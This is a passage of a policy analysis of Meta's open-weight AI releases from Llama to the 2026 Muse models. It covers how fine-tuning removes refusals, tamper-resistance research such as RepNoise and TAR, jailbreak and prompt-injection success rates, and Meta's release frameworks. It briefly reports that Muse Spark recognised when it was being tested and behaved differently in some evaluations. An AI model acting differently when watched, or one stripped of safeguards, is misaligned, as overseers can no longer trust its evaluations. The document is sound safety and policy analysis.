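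Some obstacles remain. If the person doesn't tamper with the model, its safety tuning limits the answers to 30, which may deter someone with little skill or interest. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI safety, warns that someone may add it back by fine-tuning the model or supplying the material while it runs. Meta's licence also forbids the misuse. Email scanners and the police, the sort of defences Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, still operate, but Meta doesn't provide them.

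Most people who run models privately are not attackers. Meta told the NTIA about Meditron and other medical models, which hospitals can run locally to keep control of patients' data. That privacy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a filter is running.

### Who is responsible

Deployers decide whether the filter runs, so much of the responsibility for safety falls on them. With this in mind, New America criticized the Llama 2 guide in 2023 as too trusting and too vague.

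Meta's later guide is more specific and shows how much work is involved. It advises developers who want to tune a model for safety to write a content policy first, then give annotators detailed instructions with plenty of examples, consider having two or three people review each item, watch for bias in their judgments, and consult a privacy or legal specialist. After training, developers run safety tests and then add the filters. A bank can do all this, but two people with an idea for an app probably can't, and they may not know which steps they can safely skip.

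Other deployers can run a safety filter but have little reason to, because they get complaints from customers it wrongly blocks and don't hear from the strangers it protects.

Meta replies that deployers know their context best. According to the July post, developers had said that the safety tools were most effective when tailored to the application. Meta recommends, for instance, fine-tuning Prompt Guard on data from the application it will protect. In the April post, Meta calls safe deployment "a shared responsibility of everyone in the ecosystem".

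It makes sense for deployers to set the limits, because software for police officers has to discuss drugs and weapons in ways that a homework app should not, and Meta can't write one policy that suits both. But Meta's approach gives little assurance that deployers will pay to enforce those limits. Meta offers its own assistant, Meta AI, as an example of what a responsible developer does. The company filters prompts and responses, has special guidelines for political topics, employs outside experts to attack the system and collects users' feedback. Meta, however, has far more money than most deployers, and its reputation is at stake because the product carries its name.

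In the NTIA comment, Meta sorts the people involved into model providers, downstream developers, deployers and end users, and asks for a clear division of responsibilities among them. It wants policy to focus on end use. Under this scheme, someone who removes Llama's refusals would count as a downstream developer and would be responsible for preventing harm, even though they are the least likely to accept that duty.

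Narayanan and Kapoor call the question of responsibility "extremely messy" once people stop treating safety as a property of the model. They argue that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal tool to make them do so. As a modest start, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They also point to the "least cost avoider" principle, which assigns a duty to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply.

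Applied to the four cases, that principle would probably make the deployer responsible for running a filter in its own product and the cloud company responsible in a hosted service. When someone misuses a model on private hardware, no deployer or host is involved, so the last company that could have acted is the one that released the weights.

### Compared with what?

Meta's answer for the weight-holder therefore depends on marginal risk. It takes the idea from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others. As Meta summarises it, an assessment should compare an open model with older technologies and with closed models. If $R$ is the expected harm of some kind, the marginal risk is

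$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

This changes how to read the 900 answers in the fourth case. If the same person could have got 850 of them from a search engine or another model, and would have made the same requests anyway, the release added 50. A model can give harmful answers at a high rate and still pose a low marginal risk, and the 2023 studies measured only the rate.

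Meta uses phishing as an example. Scammers wrote phishing emails long before language models existed, and the harm comes only when somebody acts on one. Meta therefore recommends defences such as multi-factor authentication, which work however the scammer wrote the email. This is a fair argument about where to put defences, but models could still make phishing worse. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. If that makes it practical to send personalised scams to thousands of people, the number of victims could rise even though the technique is old.

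The comparison does not always favour open models, either. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, under the framework, the marginal risk of open models was low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial for sexual images of people who had not consented to them.

Meta did some testing of this kind before it released the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. It worked with outside experts to test whether the model would help people of low or moderate skill plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks, compared with using the internet. The tests covered several stages of an attack and the effect of giving the model tools. Meta also tested the model's usefulness for cyberattacks. In both areas, it reported no "meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do.

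These results are better evidence than any filter score about the risk from someone who has the model's weights, because they concern what the model can contribute to an attack. However, Meta doesn't say in the post whether the testers used a copy of the model with its refusals removed. If they used the intact model, the test could underestimate the risk, because refusals can hide abilities that tampering would expose.

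The baseline for marginal risk also moves with each release, because a released model becomes part of what people can already use. A series of releases could therefore each have a low marginal risk and still add up to a large increase in harm. Whoever makes the comparison has to choose a starting point, and a company will be inclined to choose a recent one.

Progress since 2024 has weakened the comparison with search engines. By 2026, leading models can write, run and correct long programs with little supervision, whereas a search engine can only find a description of an attack. The finding of low marginal risk for vulnerability discovery is the one most likely to be out of date, because it depended on how good models were at the task.

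The comparison with other models is harder to judge. If several developers have already published the weights of similarly capable models, one more release from Meta may change little, even if all of the models are dangerous. This argument doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of ability. Even if a closed model already has the same abilities, an open release can still add risk, because the closed model's developer can monitor accounts and keep filters running. Meta told the NTIA that those safeguards are fallible and that closed weights might leak, but the possibility of a leak raises the baseline risk less than an actual open release would.

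Meta also predicted in its comment that open models would match and then exceed closed ones. If that happens, tampered copies of later models would be able to do more, and results from Llama 3.1 would be less useful for judging those models. Testers would need to make a new comparison for each release, using a copy whose refusals they had already removed.

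## 2024 to 2025: tamper-resistant weights and Meta's rules for release

Llama Guard has no effect when someone runs the weights without it. A safeguard that still works in that case has to be part of the weights and survive further training. If nobody can build one, the developer can at least find out before release what a tampered copy could do. Researchers worked on both problems in 2024 and 2025, often with Meta's models, and in February 2025 Meta published its rules for deciding which models to release.

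### Weights that resist further training

If Jain and colleagues are right, refusals are easy to remove because safety tuning leaves the abilities underneath them in place. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to damage those abilities too. As a model processes text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, called representations, which the next layer works from. Their method, RepNoise, changes the weights until the representations of harmful text resemble random noise, so that later training has little to revive. It does this by lowering

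$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the model's error on harmless text, which should stay low, and $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the representations of harmful text are from noise. The last term, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, is the model's error when it predicts harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training increases this error. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the three terms.

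Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, then fine-tuned both this version and the ordinary model on harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary model's harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise version's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. The RepNoise version scored almost the same as the original on general tests and learned new harmless tasks just as well, which matters because many companies download open models to fine-tune them.

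The method gave no protection when the researchers left the earliest layers unchanged. They also acknowledged that more intensive training, or harmful examples from a different source, could still defeat it.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated tampering attacks during training. They tested their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), on the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled its representations of a dangerous subject, and then trained it using two nested loops.

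In the inner loop, the software takes a copy of the weights and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, as an attacker would. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.) In the outer loop, it measures how much of the dangerous knowledge the attacked copy has regained, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would regain less. It then starts again from the adjusted weights, with a fresh sample of attacks. The researchers ran the outer loop 750 times. Written as a formula, the aim is

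$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the unattacked model has kept its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$s say how much each goal counts.

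It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the model after 64 steps of an attacker's training. The software therefore calculates the correction for the attacked copy and applies it to the original as an approximation.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's error large, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would have been set back very little. Training for uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its probability over many possible next tokens, worked better and hindered the attack throughout.

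Tamirisa and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge close to, but not part of, what someone would need to build a weapon or break into a computer. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. The figures after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Llama 3 without TAR | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
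|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

None of the four other methods in the comparison kept the biosecurity score below 61% after the attacks, so this was a large improvement. But the model scored about 11 percentage points lower on general knowledge, on average. An airline that chose the tamper-resistant version would get a noticeably less able assistant in return for protection against tampering with the weights, which its customers can't do anyway because they can only send the assistant text.

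TAR did much less to protect refusals, which the 2023 studies had removed. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

Average results overstate the resistance to tampering, because someone who holds the weights can try several kinds of fine-tuning and keep the copy that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied with the kind of fine-tuning.

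### How well the resistance held up

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), four of whom had also worked on the 2023 study of accidental damage, re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the original tests, in some cases only chance variation between runs, could make either defence fail. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds.

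Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder, but they ask developers to state exactly what a defence is supposed to withstand, as burglary ratings do for safes. A safe rated TL-15 should hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks.

Their paper also describes moderation, monitoring and access controls as "inapplicable once the weights are open", and cites the Llama Guard paper among its examples. That is true for someone who has the weights and doesn't want a filter, but it is overstated for an airline that wants one.

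According to a review of the field by Casper and colleagues, published in final form in March 2026, the best resistance to tampering that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred training steps. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, a defence could withstand many steps, the field's usual measure of success, without making tampering expensive. They leave open whether the difficulty of finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down more.

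With enough training on enough data, they write, anyone can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them burdensome. The TAR paper suggests an upper limit on how burdensome it needs to be. Its threat model excludes attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original model's training compute, because they could train their own model without safeguards. Several hundred training steps is far below that limit.

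*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines how these defences erode as training continues. It classifies fifteen defences, tests six, and points out that the attacker alone decides how long to train.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *TamperBench*, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 and five defended versions of it. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while losing no more than a tenth of its general ability. The limit on lost ability matters because careless training can produce a model that agrees to everything but can do hardly anything. When the researchers lifted the limit, one model's accuracy on general questions fell from 59% to 18%.

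TAR lowered Llama 3's worst score by 0.12 in these tests. But even before any tampering, the TAR version answered about 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. In preliminary tests, the researchers also found that two larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

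The defences did better against milder threats. CRL didn't help against deliberate tampering, but it reduced Llama 3's average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Booster cut the harmfulness of an Alibaba model from 0.56 to 0.07 when the training was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful. This roughly resembles what might happen if a customer of a hosted service uploaded a file with a few bad examples. However, Hossain and colleagues had tuned Booster against that particular attack, and on a Llama 3 base model the same approach only reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.41.

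So honest deployers and cloud companies, whom Meta's filters already help, may have the most to gain from this research at the moment. They would still have to test what they build. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. For example, an airline that tests its assistant in March and retrains it in April on nearly the same emails can't assume that the March result still applies.

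### Leaving the knowledge out

Methods like TAR try to suppress what a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text related to biological threats from the training data, so that their models wouldn't learn the material at all and later fine-tuning would have to teach it from the beginning. According to Casper and colleagues, the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, whereas dozens of steps have been enough to undo the best methods for making a trained model forget.

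The filter worked in several stages and used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents, so a developer who cares about biology would have to decide how much ordinary science to give up.

Filtering training data seems to suit some dangers much better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that removing the data for a whole field of science or engineering can build a lasting safeguard into a model, but that removing toxic text or trying to shape whether a model refuses does not. This may be because a model has to learn the facts of virology from somewhere, while very few examples can teach it to be rude or obedient. Computer security is harder still to filter, because the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. No filter could remove what a model needs to write a text message that appears to come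 from a bank.

Meta's decision to leave toxic text in Llama 2's training data looks slightly better in light of the later research, because removing it would probably have done little to stop tampering.

Even for biology the results are mixed. OpenAI's researchers tested a form of filtering on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, but they can't easily check, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering took. A filter also has to work in every language on the internet, and larger models may need a stricter one if they can learn a subject from fewer examples. A developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and might then have to train the model again.

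The most serious limit is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when the prompt included a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Many assistants can now search the web and add what they find to their own prompts. The developer of a closed model could monitor and block searches for this material, but anyone who has a model's weights can connect it to any search tool without monitoring.

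A model's lack of knowledge might still be a handicap, because human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a technique for suppressing harmful answers helped when the prompt contained the information, but fine-tuning could remove that protection. No known safeguard withstands both tampering and a prompt that supplies the missing knowledge.

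### Testing a tampered copy before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can tamper with its own model to test the effects, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. In July it postponed the release for more safety testing, and it fine-tuned the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks. It then compared the result with models that were already available. As Petropoulos and colleagues recount, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss posed no greater danger than existing models, open or closed, and released it.

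This kind of test avoids the weakness in Meta's published tests of Llama 3.1, where readers couldn't tell whether refusals had hidden some of the model's abilities. But it doesn't change the weights. Its only use is to inform the release decision, so it protects people only if a bad result would lead the company to hold the model back.

The comparison is also a judgment of marginal risk, so its baseline moves as developers release new models. Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI made this judgment under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability and published no comparable tests.

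Casper and colleagues know of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. They also read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six organisations mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some meant the data for later tuning rather than the original training text. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. The sample did not include Llama, and Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken steps they did not document.

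One reason for the silence, according to Tamirisa and colleagues, is that companies have little incentive to pay for such safeguards. The work is a risky investment, and even a good result will offer only limited protection. They see one possible incentive in American liability law, which requires developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. If a model is easy to turn to seriously harmful ends, a court might find that its developer had not taken such care.

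### How many altered models are in circulation

The 2023 studies showed that people could remove a model's safeguards, and later counts show that many have. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Petropoulos and colleagues also describe thousands of such models publicly available on Hugging Face, and hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone within months of its release.

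These figures are rough and hard to interpret. They may overstate the number of separate efforts, since several uploads could be copies of one altered model in different file formats. They also leave out private copies. Nobody has a reliable record of which models descend from which, because compiling one with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

Still, thousands of public examples are hard to reconcile with the sophisticated, well-resourced developer described in Meta's 2024 comment to the NTIA. Most people who want such a model now don't need to make one.

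The number of altered models does not measure how many people they have harmed, since some of the people who download them are researchers, novelists or users tired of refusals. The best evidence of harm comes from image generators, not from text models like Llama. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

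### Meta's Frontier AI Framework

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* followed from international safety commitments the company signed in May 2024. Meta (2025) published version 1.1 on 3 February 2025. The framework covers only catastrophic risks from Meta's most advanced future models, so it supplements the company's other safety work.

Meta begins with six outcomes it wants to prevent. Three involve computer crime, such as an automated break-in at a company with excellent security, and three involve chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios that describe an essential step in an attack. Tests then show whether a model could help someone carry out that step. Fraud is on the list only at a very large scale, where a model runs whole scams from the first contact with the victim to the movement of the money.

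The framework sorts models into three levels of risk.

| Level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development |
| High | It gives significant help with a scenario but doesn't enable one | Doesn't release the model, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
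| Moderate | It gives no significant help with a scenario | Releases the model, with protections that depend on the kind of release |

To assign a level, experts weigh the evidence and senior managers make the final decision. Meta writes that the science of evaluation is not yet good enough to separate the levels by a fixed score.

In principle, these rules address tampering more directly than Llama Guard does, because nobody outside Meta can tamper with a dangerous model's weights if Meta never publishes them, unless they leak. The framework goes further than Meta's earlier arguments about shared responsibility because it makes Meta alone responsible for deciding whether to release the weights. How much protection it gives depends on how Meta measures the risk.

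The word "uniquely" creates a difficulty. A model reaches the critical level only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model, and Meta considers only outcomes that nobody could already achieve with existing tools. This is again a test of marginal risk, but a strict one. Suppose Meta and another company each develop a model that could run a devastating cyberattack, and the other company releases its model first. On a literal reading, Meta's model would no longer be unique, so it would not reach the critical level and Meta could publish it.

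### What the framework leaves open about tampering

Meta says in the framework that it intends to keep releasing models openly. It defines a "full release" as making a model, whether pre-trained, fine-tuned or both, available outside the company for open research and development. It doesn't set a separate, stricter threshold for full releases. Meta calls catastrophic outcomes potentially irreversible in the framework, but doesn't say the same of publishing weights. A year earlier, however, it had told the American government that it could not patch an open model like ordinary software.

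The distinction would matter for a model that gives significant help with a biological attack when its refusals are removed, but none while they are in place. Without refusals, the model is high risk, and the framework calls for Meta to add protections until the risk is moderate. If Meta counted the refusals as one of those protections, it could publish the weights. Anyone able to remove the refusals would then have the high-risk version, and Meta could do nothing about it.

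Whether the framework permits this depends on its section about testing. There, Meta promises to consider how it will release a model, and to prepare the test version with the "tools and scaffolding" that an attacker might use to make the model more capable. Scaffolding is software around a model that helps it plan, use tools and work through long tasks. The framework never mentions testing a model after someone has removed its safeguards, though a reader could argue that fine-tuning is such a tool, and that a test for a full release should therefore use a copy without refusals.

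Two other passages count against that reading. The most explicit passage on whether protections withstand jailbreaks and other hostile prompts concerns models that Meta does not plan to release outside the company. In its definition of frontier AI, Meta also says that it will often evaluate a model "embedded in a system". That makes sense for Meta AI, but anyone who has the weights can discard the system.

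On the available evidence, Meta did not report a worst-case fine-tuning test for Llama 3 or Llama 4. Casper and colleagues looked for such tests and knew only of OpenAI's. The framework gives examples of the protections Meta uses: fine-tuning, misuse filters, planned responses, checks against sanctions lists, blocking by location, and staged release. The examples don't include tamper-resistant training or removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, though Meta doesn't present the list as complete.

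Staged release is the one item that could help with open weights, because a developer can watch how a small group uses a model before publishing the weights, after which it can no longer monitor their use. Fine-tuning and filters still help deployers. Sanctions checks and blocking by location may slow the first download, but they don't stop people from sharing copies.

Most of the direct work on tamper resistance for Llama came from outside Meta. Rosati and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues worked at universities, non-profit institutes and small companies, and they could run their experiments because Meta had published the weights. This partly supports Meta's claim that openness lets outsiders make models safer. But only Meta could have built such a defence into the official weights before release. After 2024 it had good reasons to hesitate, because TAR made Llama 3 less useful and Qi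 and colleagues had shown how easily TAR could fail.

The framework ends with Meta's plans for further research, which include better evaluations, more robust protections and "more advanced methods for performing post-release monitoring of open source AI models". It doesn't describe how such monitoring would work on a computer Meta can't access.

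## 2026: from closed Muse Spark to open weights again

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in the family that replaced Llama, but did not release its weights. Fortune (2026) reported that few people could use it outside Meta's own products, whereas anyone could download and modify the company's earlier models. About six months later, Meta published the weights of an updated version. This raised the question, which Meta had mostly avoided with Llama, of how much of a model's measured safety came from the model itself and how much from safeguards on the servers running it.

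### Which safeguards would survive a download

In its safety report on Muse Spark, Meta rated the model for three kinds of catastrophic risk. It rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control (AI that people can no longer direct or shut down) "moderate or lower". For chemical and biological weapons, Meta treated the model as "high risk" before applying safeguards, because Muse Spark did well enough on tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting that Meta couldn't rule out a real contribution to an attack. With the safeguards in place, Meta lowered this rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model in Meta AI.

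The lower rating applies to the whole product. The table covers the safeguards that Meta describes in the report and in a launch-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It sorts them by what would happen to them if someone downloaded the model.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of the training data | Weights | Stays, but people can teach the model the missing material or put it in a prompt |
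| Safety training | Weights | Stays until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Guardrails in the product, such as filters | Meta's servers | Missing unless the deployer adds its own |
| Automated monitoring of live traffic | Meta's servers | Missing |
| Detection of persistent misuse and tracking of suspicious users over time | Meta's servers | Missing |

Data filtering is the safeguard most likely to withstand tampering, but it can't have been enough here. Developers filter data before training, so the version Meta rated before applying safeguards had presumably been trained on filtered data, and it was still likely to be high risk. Meta doesn't explain in the post what it removed.

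Part of Muse Spark's safety training was new. Meta had previously taught its models to handle particular situations one at a time, for instance by refusing or pointing to a trusted source. For Muse Spark, it turned its guidelines into testable principles and also trained the model on the reasons behind them, so that it would better handle unforeseen cases. This could well help against an unfamiliar jailbreak, but there is no obvious reason it would help against fine-tuning, because the reasons are stored in the same weights as the rules.

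Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, a test about information that could support biological weapons, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Meta measured these refusals on the deployed system, so the score reflects both the model and its filters. An airline thinking of downloading such a model would want to know how often the model refuses without those filters.

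Meta did publish both figures for jailbreaks that asked for help with cyber misuse. These succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against Meta AI, so most of the protection in that test came from the weights. Software that adapted its attack over several turns of conversation got forbidden content from Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

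Outside testers also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. It can keep making such fixes for as long as it runs the model. Apollo Research, another outside group, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

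### Why Meta kept the weights

According to TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that the company kept Muse Spark closed because the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly for biological risk. TelecomLive adds that Meta did not think it could safely contain those risks in an open release.

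This fits the safety report. If Meta had published the weights in April, the last three safeguards in the table would have disappeared, and anyone able to fine-tune the model could have removed the safety training. The "high risk" rating would then have applied. In 2024 Meta had asked policymakers to focus on how people deploy a model, whether or not its weights are public. But with Muse Spark it treated publishing the weights as a risk that no deployer's filter could offset.

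Safety may not have been the only reason. Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reported that Meta also kept Muse Wonder, a stronger model released in October, closed and planned to sell the best versions directly to businesses. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that Wang said in the same month Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

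Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, though it could also have used its own argument about marginal risk to make a case for opening it. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on bottlenecks, the practical obstacles that usually stop people from carrying out an attack. The best open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. The tests may have been short (53.3 and 66.7 are what 8 and 10 correct answers out of 15 would give), so the gaps may not mean much. Still, at least one model that anyone could download was already in the same range as Muse Spark.

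Later versions got similar ratings. In a July report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) again found high risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and moderate or lower risk after them. A variant that runs several agents together on hard problems kept the original's ratings, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

### The rules for open release in version 2

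On the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced its 2025 release rules with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The first version never mentioned testing a model after someone had removed its safeguards. The second fills much of that gap.

Meta now typically bases a model's risk level on a version without safety measures, because refusals can hide what a model knows. In its tests of Muse Spark, Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the comparison of chemical and biological abilities because Claude refused so many of the questions. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would have made Claude appear to know very little.

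If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it promises to go further and train the model on the dangerous subject, to estimate how capable anyone could make it. It may also fine-tune a copy to stop refusing. For cyberattacks, the framework requires testing a fine-tuned model before an open release. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss in 2025.

Meta also has to show that its safeguards work against a realistic attacker, which varies with the kind of release. For a closed model, Meta assumes the attacker can only send prompts. For open weights and services that let customers fine-tune a model, it also considers adversaries "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training."

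Under these rules, Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If the weights are open, those safeguards must withstand an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and outside testers had not confirmed any defence that does so for long. Applied strictly, the rules should therefore prevent Meta from openly releasing any model it rates as high risk before safeguards, unless it has found a much better defence. They would have ruled out an open release of the original Muse Spark, which is consistent with Wang's explanation.

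Meta also changed its baseline. Under the 2025 rules, it compared a model with all existing tools, including other companies' models. In Version 2, the baseline is what people could do with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Another company's release therefore no longer reduces the added risk attributed to a Meta model, at least in the definition of which outcomes count.

However, Meta says only that it "may" fine-tune away the refusals and will "consider" adversaries who can retrain the model, and it sets no pass mark for a retrained copy. Its pass marks are for refusals. In its example for BioTIER, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks. Meta can raise these figures for riskier models or releases. Muse Spark passed the 80% mark easily with its filters on, but someone who has a model's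 weights could reduce a similar score to almost nothing.

Version 2 is also less strict about models at the critical level. Under the 2025 rules, Meta would stop developing such a model, but now it may continue if safeguards keep the catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. Meta's chief AI officer oversees the process, and either he or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve a model.

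Meta promises to publish a report on each frontier model and to update it promptly if a closed model becomes an open one. When Meta releases a model's weights, or soon afterwards, readers should therefore be able to see what it tested.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, meaning Meta trained it to imitate the larger model. Muse Glimmer can use tools, write code and carry out multi-step tasks. It runs on a single good graphics card without a network connection, so users can keep what they do with it private.

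Meta chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses, whereas the Llama licences had prohibited certain harmful ones. On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026).

Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the model card for the compressed version, recommends deploying Muse Glimmer "as part of an overall AI system with additional guardrails". The Llama 4 card gave almost the same advice and then named Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, but the new card names neither. It also refers to tests of Muse Glimmer combined with "those safeguards" to filter prompts and responses, although it hasn't identified any safeguards by that point. A deployer can't tell from this which filters Meta used or how well they worked.

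All the protections that Meta lists for Muse Glimmer are in the weights, so fine-tuning can weaken any of them. Meta trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, including how to handle permissions and resist prompt injection, and then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations of its policy. It also used synthetic data to teach the model to be careful with private information.

Meta didn't have to apply its new rules for open releases to Muse Glimmer, because the model is less capable than Muse Spark and so doesn't count as "Frontier AI" under the framework. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated all three catastrophic risks as moderate or lower. In the card, Meta doesn't describe any test of a fine-tuned copy. Meta's card for the uncompressed model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers the same four evaluation areas: harmful content, actions taken as an agent, privacy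 and catastrophic risk.

Only the chemical and biological rating came from new tests. Meta inferred the other two from the original Muse Spark's ratings, on the grounds that Muse Glimmer is weaker. This is reasonable as far as abilities go, since a weaker model should be less useful to an attacker. But Meta had based Muse Spark's cyber rating partly on its refusals and on monitoring for misuse. Anyone who has Muse Glimmer's weights can remove its refusals, and Meta can't monitor how they use it. The inference therefore depends entirely on Muse Glimmer being too weak to do serious damage.

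Meta compared Muse Glimmer with other open models on biology and chemistry. It performed about as well as Google's and Alibaba's models of similar size, and worse than the much larger Kimi K3 on all six tests. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to create new threats. This was another marginal-risk argument, with other companies' AI models as the baseline. Version 2 had dropped that comparison when defining which catastrophes count. The results also offer some reassurance about tampering, because someone who wants an unrestricted model for biology would do better to tamper with Kimi K3 if they have the hardware to run it.

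The more immediate risk for most users is prompt injection, because Muse Glimmer is designed to read web pages, documents and messages and then act on them. In a version of the AgentDojo benchmark, injected instructions succeeded in 28.4% of attempts against it, compared with 25.6% for Google's model and 40.3% for Alibaba's. In the model card, Meta recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions but doesn't mention LlamaFirewall, which had sharply reduced such attacks in the company's own tests.

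### Zuckerberg's essay and what it means for weights

With Muse Glimmer, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He finds it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, because hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked in the past.

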